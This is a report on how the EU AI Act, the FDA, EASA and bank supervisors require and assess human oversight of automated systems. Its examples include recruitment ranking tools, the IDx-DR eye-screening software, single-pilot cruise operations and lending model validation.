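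- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless there is proper human review
- prepares for an assessment, for example by converting CVs to a common file format

The role people play in the process can help show that the system's own task is small enough for an exemption. But the Commission warns that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". It wants all four conditions for exemption to be read narrowly, and says that software that scores or ranks people does not meet the procedural condition. Software that recommends an outcome for a particular case doesn't count as preparatory.

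The third condition comes with a description of "proper" human review, which must be meaningful and comprehensive. If a tool flags a past hiring decision as inconsistent with similar ones, for example, the reviewer must weigh that finding together with the material behind the original decision. The tool must also explain the discrepancy, because a flag alone would give the reviewer too little to work with.

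A system that profiles people can never use the filter to avoid high-risk classification. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate aspects of people such as their performance, reliability or economic situation. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that systems for recruitment and credit assessment usually profile people in some way. Most ranking tools will therefore remain high-risk however much discretion recruiters keep. Even a tool that checks whether recruiters follow company policy loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

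Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt from the high-risk rules. A provider that claims an exemption has to document its reasons before marketing the system and enter the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can later reclassify the system and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Buyers may object before the authority does. Osborne Clarke expects customers to refuse a system if they disagree with the provider's classification, because a wrong one could leave them using a high-risk system without the documents and controls the Act requires.

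The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, and its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* listed 23 July as the end of the consultation. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow the Commission's interpretation.

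### A recruitment tool from design to market

Suppose a software company is developing a tool that ranks job applicants and hopes to sell it to a logistics firm that receives 400 applications for each supervisor's post. The Act prescribes the steps that follow.

The company begins with a risk assessment, which must cover foreseeable misuse. Its tests show that the tool gives low scores to people with long gaps in their careers, which disadvantages parents and people who have been ill. The company can also foresee that a busy recruiter will read the top 20 applications and ignore the other 380, because employers buy the tool to save time. An override button alone would not deal with this risk, because the recruiter would not open the low-ranked applications and so would have no reason to change their ranking.

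The company therefore designs the interface to show the recruiter some of those applications. Each day the screen includes several low-ranked candidates in random positions, and the recruiter assesses them before seeing their scores. The company also adds an override function and a stop function. To make stopping safe, the stop function holds back any unsent letters, because a sudden halt could leave half the candidates with rejection letters and the others with no assessment.

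Some measures depend on the employer's staff. The company decides that recruiters should complete a half-day course, handle no more than 60 files a day and read a weekly sample of rejected applications. It writes these measures into the instructions for use, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the company left out the daily limit, the employer would have no specific duty to limit how many files recruiters handle each day.

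The company then carries out a conformity assessment to show that its system meets the Act's requirements. This is mandatory before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service (VDE, *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act*, 2026). For recruitment software, the company does the assessment itself. According to Openlayer, which sells AI testing software, the work involves compiling technical documentation, building quality management records to support a declaration of conformity, and registering the system in the EU database.

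After the sale, the logistics firm has duties of its own. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A recruiter lacks authority if they need a director's permission to interview a low-ranked candidate, and lacks support if their bonus depends on clearing 100 files a day, even if the figure in the instructions is 60. As a deployer, the firm may still organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures, under another paragraph of the article reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*.

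Many deployers are poorly prepared to show that they have done this. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that teams often offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart identifies who is responsible, but it can't show that the recruiter has finished the course or is allowed to overrule the tool.

A deployer can also become a provider. If the logistics firm bought software for sorting invoices and adapted it to rank job applicants, it would change the software's intended purpose and take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. The firm may have no one able to redesign the interface.

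### Who checks the oversight

In the recruitment example, nobody outside the software company has to examine the oversight before the tool is first used on an applicant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) distinguishes this procedure, known as internal control, from assessment by a third party. Internal control is the usual route for systems used in employment, credit, public services and critical infrastructure.

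The main exception within Annex III is biometric systems, whose providers need a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products), at least until harmonised standards exist for them to apply. AI in a regulated product such as a medical device goes through the assessment that the product's safety law requires.

For most Annex III systems, a regulator's acceptance means that it has not objected. The provider decides whether its system is high-risk and what "effective" oversight means, tests its design against that interpretation and signs the declaration of conformity. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documents and order changes, but usually after the system has begun to affect people. The provider knows its system better than an outside assessor would, and examining every recruitment tool before sale would delay many products,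 good and bad. But the provider also has a commercial reason to find its own oversight adequate.

Self-assessment makes business buyers important, because a large employer's procurement team may be the first outsiders to ask how the stop function works or how the company tested the screen recruiters use. A small employer may accept the declaration of conformity without asking. Job applicants have no part in the assessment.

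### Postponed duties and an unfinished standard

The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the original deadlines.

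Some systems will have even longer, because the Act generally does not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Commission's draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but they predate the amending law, so that date may have moved with the others. An employer could therefore keep using an old ranking tool for years without the provider ever having to meet Article 14.

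One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated this October, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026 and are still developing the others.

Providers want these standards because following them brings a legal advantage. The European Commission explains that once it lists a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a system that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Without a listed standard, a provider has to justify its own interpretation of Article 14.

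The future standard on oversight is still a draft, numbered prEN 18229-3. In March the Serbian standards institute listed it under the title "Transparency and human oversight" (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). The drafters have since split the subjects into logging (Part 1), transparency (Part 2) and human oversight (Part 3). The German standards institute published the Part 3 draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The drafting committee still has to produce a final version, which the Commission will review before deciding whether to list it.

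The draft's headings are more specific than Article 14. They cover the time a person has to react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible, how to handle overloaded overseers, how to test for automation bias, and limits on the risk that a provider may leave for deployers to manage. DIN also lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which Article 14 mentions in a single clause. For remote biometric identification, the draft has sections on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other. The two-person check depends on that independence, because a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict is likely to agree with it. The headings don't show how strict the requirements are, and they may still change.

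The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. It covers events that help a deployer monitor the system and events that help explain a hazardous situation. Its section on remote biometric identification also covers recording who took part in a review. These records would help an investigator find out whether two people checked a match.

### What a Spanish inspector may ask to see

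Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guide to Article 14 that gives providers more practical advice (AESIA, 2025). It developed the guide through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out the rules with officials. The guide is not binding, and the agency intends to revise it to reflect the amended Act and the European standards.

The agency's most useful proposal is a forced-error mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch to see whether its overseers notice. In one example, software that proposes welfare payments suggests an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. A recruitment version might put a candidate who lacks a required licence at the top of the list. AESIA would restrict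 the mode to test environments, because an error planted in a live system could lead to a wrong decision about a real person.

Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, so an on-screen warning might be enough to comply. The forced-error test addresses this weakness by measuring whether the warning makes any difference.

AESIA's guide is also stricter than the Act in usually recommending that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when volumes are high. It is reluctant to recommend fully automated action that a person can reverse afterwards, because the harm may be hard to undo. This is reasonable for the guide's example of an insulin pump, where a doctor confirms each dose before the patient receives it. It is less convincing for 400 job applications, where the volume encourages rubber-stamping. The headings of the draft European standard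 differ in emphasis, covering retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, the agency expects a way to deactivate the system immediately and a log of the action the system proposed and the action the person took. An inspector could compare these entries to calculate how often recruiters disagreed with the tool.

The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that can support the technical file, including governance plans, a description of the system's level of autonomy, and manuals for the stop mechanism and the forced-error mode. Of these documents, 24 concern how the system and its interface handle the Act's other requirements, such as data governance and cybersecurity. The forced-error manual, which describes the function, is the only one that deals specifically with forced errors. The guide recommends evaluating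 staff after their training, but the list does not expressly include the overseers' test results, so a provider could assemble all 32 documents without knowing whether anyone using its product catches mistakes.

### Can "effective" be measured?

Article 14 contains no minimum detection rate, review time or staffing level, and phrases such as "commensurate with the risks" and "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify its duties. This is a serious problem when providers assess themselves. Two companies could sell similar ranking tools, one with tested recruiters and the other with a warning banner, and both could declare their oversight effective. An authority challenging the banner would have no figure in the law to rely on, and a buyer would learn very little from comparing the declarations.

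There is also a good case for a flexible standard. A doctor confirming an insulin dose and a recruiter reading CVs face different risks and have different amounts of time, so a single number would be too lax for one or impossible for the other. Numerical requirements can also distort behaviour. If the law required recruiters to override 5 per cent of rankings, those using an accurate tool would have to reject good recommendations to comply. A minimum reading time would be easy to meet by leaving a file open without reading it.

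These arguments count against setting one threshold for every system. They are much weaker against requiring each provider to choose and justify a measure and a pass mark for its own system before sale. Suppose the software company plants 20 errors among 100 test applications. Recruiters using one screen catch 16 of the errors and wrongly change 4 of the 80 correct results. A second group, using a different screen, catches 6 errors and changes no correct results. The first screen clearly supports better oversight, and the company can say so without claiming that catching 80 per cent of errors is the right standard for every product.

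Catching 16 of the 20 planted errors in such a test is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 58 and 92 per cent, because the sample is so small. Recruiters who know they are being tested may also concentrate harder than usual. Errors make up a fifth of the test but may be far rarer at work, where long runs of correct results dull attention. A provider would need larger tests, preferably some under realistic workloads, before relying on the result.

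Article 14 allows this approach but doesn't clearly require it. The draft standard may require it, since it has sections on reaction time and on testing for automation bias. If the final version requires only a documented test, a provider whose recruiters caught 6 of 20 errors might still benefit from the presumption of conformity, and the authority would have to prove that the provider's oversight was ineffective.

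## How medical and aviation regulators approve automation

Under the AI Act, most providers will judge for themselves whether their oversight is effective. Makers of medical devices and aircraft have long had to persuade a regulator first. If more human control makes automation easier to approve, their experience should show it.

In the US, software can be exempt from medical device regulation if a doctor can check the basis of its advice, but the regulator has also authorised software that detects an eye disease without a clinician reading the image. In Europe, researchers working for the aviation regulator could not show that airliners would be as safe with one pilot at the controls during cruise as with two, even with the second pilot resting on board.

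### Decision support that a doctor can check

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, excludes some software from the legal definition of a medical device. A developer whose product falls outside the definition doesn't need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
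- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports health care professionals, or makes recommendations to them, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, and not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January. To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, identify the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the doctor relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or corrupted data.

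Two of the FDA's examples show how this information affects whether software is regulated as a device. One tool ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient using a database of clinical studies. It is not regulated as a device because the doctor can read the full studies, see the reasons for the ranking and see which studies best match the patient. A similar tool for depression treatments is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. The doctor makes the final choice in both cases, but only the first tool gives the doctor enough information to disagree with it for good reasons.

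The doctor also needs time to review the software's advice, and the FDA does not accept that a professional can do this independently when a decision is critical and time-sensitive. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can escape regulation, but the same software is a device if it predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is also a device, although a clinician decides how to respond. The FDA's reason is automation bias, in which people may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert prompted them. It expects this bias to increase when decisions are urgent. However, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

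Whether software is exempt from FDA regulation as a medical device depends on the kind of data it analyses as well as on the doctor's control. Software that drafts a radiation treatment plan from a patient's scans is a device even if a clinician reviews every plan, because it analyses images. The FDA would not regulate a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary, but it would regulate the same tool if it analysed the scan.

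This year the FDA relaxed its position on software that gives a single answer. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* compares the new text with the 2022 version and finds that it permits such outputs more explicitly. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. For example, a tool could recommend one particular antibiotic for the doctor to consider. This makes sense when the alternatives are plainly worse, but it gives doctors less reason to think, since they only have to agree with an answer instead of choosing from a list.

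The FDA commissioner presented the changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Gonzalez and Newberger in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). They found it unusual for the agency to make such substantial revisions without asking for public comment. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects the changes to let more products reach the market without FDA review.

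In this part of medicine, then, human control can remove the need for approval, not just make approval easier. Developers qualify by making review possible, and they don't have to prove that doctors catch mistakes. The guidance mentions only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

### An eye test without an eye specialist

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. This damage to the retina's blood vessels, caused by diabetes, can eventually lead to blindness, and treatment works best when doctors find it early. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year. No clinician has to interpret the images. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues,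 2018), IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

To test the software, the company, IDx, enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer took more detailed images with a different camera, without knowing the software's result. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded those images, and their majority verdict was the standard for judging the software.

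IDx and the FDA had set two targets in advance. The software had to detect at least 85 per cent of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 82.5 per cent of the others (its specificity). Of the 819 participants whose results the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had the disease and the software detected 173 of them, or 87.4 per cent. It cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5 per cent. IDx had recruited extra people with poor blood-sugar control to find more cases. After correcting for this, Abràmoff and colleagues estimated sensitivity at 87.2 per cent and specificity at 90.7 per cent.

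Sensitivity exceeded the target only narrowly, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the target. Another 40 participants had no complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent. However, the software detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

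In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly detected only 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases. Those studies involved different patients, so the figures do not prove that the software is better than a specialist. The trial also had no group in which specialists checked the software's results, so it could not show how many of the 25 missed cases a specialist would have found.

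For many patients, the realistic alternative to the software was no eye examination. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* quotes an FDA official as saying that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor each year. If the FDA had required a specialist to read every image, part of the shortage that the software was supposed to relieve would have remained.

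### What replaced the human reader

The FDA restricts IDx-DR to adults who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, according to its decision summary, which the medical software consultancy Innolitics reproduces. Clinics can use it only on a doctor's order and with one model of camera. The software first checks whether the photographs are good enough, and if it cannot produce a result, staff must retest the patient or refer them. Doctors should still review the result and advise the patient, but they do not have to interpret the image themselves.

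Specialists still examine the patients whom the software refers. Suppose 1,000 patients with usable photographs include 200 with more than mild disease. At the trial's corrected accuracy, the software would refer about 174 of the 200 and about 74 people who did not need referral. Specialists would examine roughly 250 patients instead of 1,000 and would catch the false alarms. But they would not see the 26 patients whom the software missed, who would have to wait for a later test.

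The limits do not make up for everything a human reader might notice. IDx-DR looks for one disease, while a specialist examining the same eye might spot another. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. The FDA responded with a warning that the product does not screen for glaucoma and that patients should have a separate examination for it. This depends on patients attending the kind of appointment that many of them already miss.

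Updates create a further difficulty, because a trial tests only one version of the software. IDx locked its algorithm before the trial began and gave the FDA a protocol for later changes, which specified how large a change would require a new application. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for specified changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, but the FDA has to judge the manufacturer's method of testing an update before the update exists.

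The authorisation also made clearance easier for later developers. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that the decision created a new class of device, in which developers could seek clearance by comparing their products with IDx-DR. Two other autonomous tests for the same disease have since gained clearance, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Their developers did not have to argue from scratch that software could do this job without a specialist. IDx-DR is still on sale, under the name LumineticsCore.

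### Aviation's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority the human keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The table follows the scheme in EASA's March 2024 concept paper.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers, organises or analyses information | Makes every decision |
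| 1B | Helps with a choice, for example by suggesting a radio frequency | Makes every decision, and can reject the suggestion |
| 2A | Carries out decisions automatically, for example during a landing | Monitors the system, and can check and override every decision |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself, as a virtual co-pilot might | Shares tasks with the system, and can intervene in every action |
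| 3A | Decides and acts largely alone, for example in flying a fleet of drones | Steps in when an alert shows that safety requires it |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | Has no role during the operation |

EASA has since added a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background without dealing directly with a user.

A developer has to classify its system by its most advanced capability, and choose the higher level if in doubt. It also has to describe who will use the system, which tasks each party performs and what happens when the system works badly. EASA expects the developer to involve representatives of those users in design and testing. A manufacturer therefore cannot finish a product and then just state that a pilot supervises it. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic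 both in normal flight and when something goes wrong.

The route to approval is more developed at the lower levels of automation. When EASA published its AI roadmap in 2023, it was already applying its early guidance to certification projects for systems that assist pilots and controllers. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes as preparation for Levels 1 and 2. Only in June 2026 did EASA (2026) release draft guidance on Level 3, covering operations in which the human is remote or absent, and the consultation closed in August. This sequence fits the idea that human control eases approval, but it could also reflect the order in which the technology matured.

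According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, EASA is considering two forms of oversight for Level 3. A person could watch from a distance and intervene when the system raises an alert, or a separate technical system could imitate a watchful human. Under the draft, a developer that showed its AI made operations safer overall could also face a slightly lower standard of assurance, except where a failure could be catastrophic.

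EASA has an equivalent of the American exemption for tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output, but it does if the organisation relies on the output without that check. Checking a sample of results is not enough.

### One pilot at the controls

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet aeroplane and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed relaxing this requirement during the cruise, when the autopilot does most of the flying. One pilot would sleep while the other flew alone, so that airlines could operate long flights with fewer crew. EASA calls this an extended minimum-crew operation.

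Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed for EASA whether having one pilot fly while the other rests would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of the field and two experiments in realistic simulators. In the version they tested, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and receive a briefing. They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

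The resting pilot does several jobs that nobody had written into the autopilot's specification, including noticing if the other pilot falls ill. A simulation study suggested that a colleague notices in about 90 seconds on average, from signs such as sweating, closed eyes or strange inputs, and can ask questions if unsure. Rutten and colleagues found that cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were not accurate enough to match this. Software that looks for illogical inputs would be slow during the cruise, because a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time. More than half of these medical events cannot be predicted at a pilot's regular health check.

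Pilots also check each other's work. An aircraft system could take over some predictable checks, but the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for the rest. A pilot working alone would have to check their own decisions, and could easily repeat a mistake when checking for it.

Waking the second pilot is a weak backup. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiment, which had few participants, did not find that grogginess harmed the crew's performance, but crews did report difficulty working together again after an interrupted rest. Most participants in the other experiment struggled to follow the rule that the woken pilot should wait before taking part, and some thought it unrealistic, especially for a captain in an emergency.

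Toilet breaks were also an obstacle. Healthy pilots use the toilet a little more than two hours apart on average, and the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for longer than that.

The study did not find that flying with a lone pilot is unsafe. Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not assess them. EASA adds that the study took current cockpits as its reference. The agency now plans to concentrate on new technology that helps two-pilot crews, and to consider smaller crews only if experience with that technology, with two pilots aboard, proves its safety benefit.

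Existing rules accept having only one alert pilot for short periods. Under EASA's guidance on controlled rest, a pilot may sleep in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery. The proposal would make this exception longer and routine, which would require much stronger evidence.

### Trading the person for evidence

A developer of medical software can often choose which safeguards to offer. It can avoid FDA review by keeping the doctor in charge, explaining the basis of every recommendation, and staying away from images and urgent decisions. Or it can remove the specialist if it accepts tight limits on use and runs a trial. Human involvement, restrictions on use and measured performance can therefore partly substitute for one another, so a product with less of one usually needs more of the others.

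IDx-DR could replace a human reader because the reader's task was narrow. The software had to answer one question about each patient, and experts could establish the right answer independently. When it failed to produce a result, the patient could go to a specialist. A second pilot's contribution is much harder to specify because it includes noticing things that nobody has listed in advance. A pilot in cruise also cannot refer a problem to someone else and wait a week for an answer. Limits on use help less in aviation because a lone pilot could have a heart attack under any permitted conditions.

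What the automation would replace also matters. IDx-DR entered a field in which many patients received no examination and specialists missed a large share of cases. Aircraft manufacturers had to match two-pilot crews, whose safety record is very good. The same error rate could be a clear improvement in one setting and unacceptable in the other. A seller that cites IDx-DR as proof that regulators accept automation without a human reader should also be able to show what its own product would replace.

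### The applications nobody sees

Lists of approved products are a poor guide to how much a human reviewer helps a system win approval, because they omit unsuccessful applications. Suppose a regulator authorised 45 of the 90 systems submitted with a human reviewer and all five submitted without one. The list would contain nine times as many systems with a reviewer, even though they were approved at half the rate. Refusals and abandoned applications rarely become public, so outsiders usually cannot calculate these rates. The single-pilot study is an exception because EASA commissioned the research and published the result, whereas a manufacturer that dropped the same idea privately would have left no public record.

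Decision-support software that meets all four conditions never enters the FDA's approval process, so some of the products that give doctors the most control are also missing from the agency's lists of authorised devices.

Even complete records would not show how reviewers affect failure rates, because developers may add reviewers to their riskiest products, which may fail for reasons unrelated to the review. The FDA did not require a comparison with and without a reviewer for IDx-DR, and it does not require such a comparison for the software it exempts.

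## What boards and bank supervisors require

The FDA authorised IDx-DR after reviewing the manufacturer's trial, but lending software rarely has to pass such a review. Supervisors approve some models, such as those a large bank uses to calculate its capital, but the bank usually decides for itself whether to use a model for ordinary lending. The people who must accept the software that decides on a €15,000 loan are therefore mostly the bank's staff and directors. Supervisors look mainly at how those people reach their decision. What staff and directors ask for depends partly on what others can blame them for.

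### When directors are liable

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have shaped the law on directors' oversight. The leading case concerned Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. When the Court of Chancery approved a settlement in 1996, it reasoned that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system through which they can learn whether the company is obeying the law.

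Delaware's supreme court adopted the oversight duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system or consciously ignore the one they have. Either breach requires bad faith, so directors who install a reasonable system and read its reports are generally not liable even if it misses something serious.

Two later cases show when a claim can survive. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to the shareholders' complaint the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report such findings. The supreme court let the case proceed in 2019. Two years later the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, whose automated flight control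 software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

By contrast, the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a 2009 case against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages. The court distinguished failing to prevent unlawful conduct from failing to foresee a bad business risk. On that reasoning, directors would rarely be liable for a lending model that misjudges defaults, but they could be liable for one that unlawfully discriminates against applicants if the board had no way to learn of the discrimination.

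A bank's board could meet this duty without having a loan officer review each decision. It would need a way for evidence of unlawful refusals to reach the directors, and some record that they discussed it. Having loan officers sign off on every application gives the board little protection if nobody collects what they find. But the duty is a weak test of oversight, because a board can set up a reporting line and read the reports without learning whether the officers catch mistakes.

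### A named manager for each part of the bank

UK regulators focus on individual executives. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulators can act against the manager personally, but they must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulators must also approve senior managers before appointment, so they will have vetted the person responsible for a bank's lending software even if they never examine the software itself.

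No senior management role is specific to AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, two regulators have told Parliament that none is needed: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness. In many firms, attention will therefore fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology, and the chief risk officer, who usually manages the risk controls. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, made clear in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the FCA would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

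An earlier technology failure suggests what "reasonable steps" can involve. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca, then TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not ensured that TSB obtained enough assurance about its supplier's readiness. The case did not involve AI, but an executive who accepts a software seller's word that its model is safe would be in a similar position.

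The regime works less well if several people share the responsibility, because each can blame another if the lending model fails. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84 per cent of firms using AI had at least one person accountable for their overall approach to it, but most named three or more accountable people or bodies for their uses of AI. Seventy-two per cent of firms named executives, 64 per cent named developers and data scientists, and 57 per cent named the business staff who use the systems.

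Firms have also asked the FCA what it expects of them. On 19 October 2026 the regulator published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and testing programmes. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, governance and accountability are one of the collection's three subjects, and firms should be ready to show evidence that they meet the regulator's expectations. A month later Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the findings did little to clarify those expectations. A manager who doesn't know which steps count as reasonable has an incentive to take visible ones, such as assigning a person to approve each decision.

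### How a bank approves a model

Banks have a more developed method for deciding whether to trust a model, called model risk management. It began as a way to control the statistical models they use to price loans and estimate losses. The bank's lending software would typically go through this process.

1. The bank enters the model in an inventory, with its purpose, its owner and its known limitations.
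2. Risk staff place it in a tier. A model that decides on €2 billion of loans goes near the top, while one that forecasts queues in branches goes near the bottom.
3. Validators who did not build the model examine its design and data, and test it on applicants whom the developers did not use.
4. A committee or senior executive approves it, rejects it or sets conditions, such as a maximum loan of €20,000.
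5. Staff monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happens.
6. The board receives reports on the most important models, including overdue validations and breached limits.

Suppose the model predicted that 300 of 10,000 borrowers would default and the bank set its tolerance at 360, but 420 defaulted. Without reopening any applications, the validators would ask whether the economy had changed, the data had deteriorated or the model had been wrong from the start. The bank might then recalibrate the model or restrict its use.

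Bank supervisors attach great importance to "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, describes this as critical analysis by experts who can find problems, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to get changes made. Data protection authorities want similar qualities in the officer who reviews a loan, but effective challenge concerns the people who examine the model. A validator whom the head of lending can overrule the day before launch lacks the standing to get changes made.

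This process is largely built-in oversight. The Federal Reserve says validation generally happens before a bank first uses a model. It allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, but the bank should then explain the model's limitations to those concerned and consider extra controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. If validation follows months later, it is later oversight, and the temporary limits protect customers in the meantime.

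A bank can compare a lending model's predictions with defaults only for the borrowers it approved, because it cannot see whether the people it refused would have repaid. When the model wrongly refuses a reliable applicant, the mistake adds no default or loss to the monthly report. The people with the best chance of noticing such mistakes are officers who read applicants' files and validators who have the bank lend to a small sample of people the model would refuse.

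### From SR 11-7 to guidance without generative AI

For 15 years, the standard guidance on model risk management was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in April 2011. It introduced effective challenge and called for a degree of independence between validators and developers and a review of each model at least once a year. It also gave the board the task of making sure that model risk stayed within the level the bank was willing to tolerate.

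The Federal Reserve replaced that letter on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, which it expects to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance ties the depth of oversight to a model's materiality, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the model and how important its purpose is. Under the guidance, a validation's rigour matters more than where the validators sit in the organisation. The governance section says banks should identify who is responsible for each activity, but it sets no specific task for the board.

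The agencies have also softened the guidance. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

The most important part of the guidance for AI is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a conventional model that calculates the loan applicant's risk of default. The footnote excludes a language model that reads her bank statements and drafts the refusal, although its mistakes could be harder to find. The guidance also excludes software that applies fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

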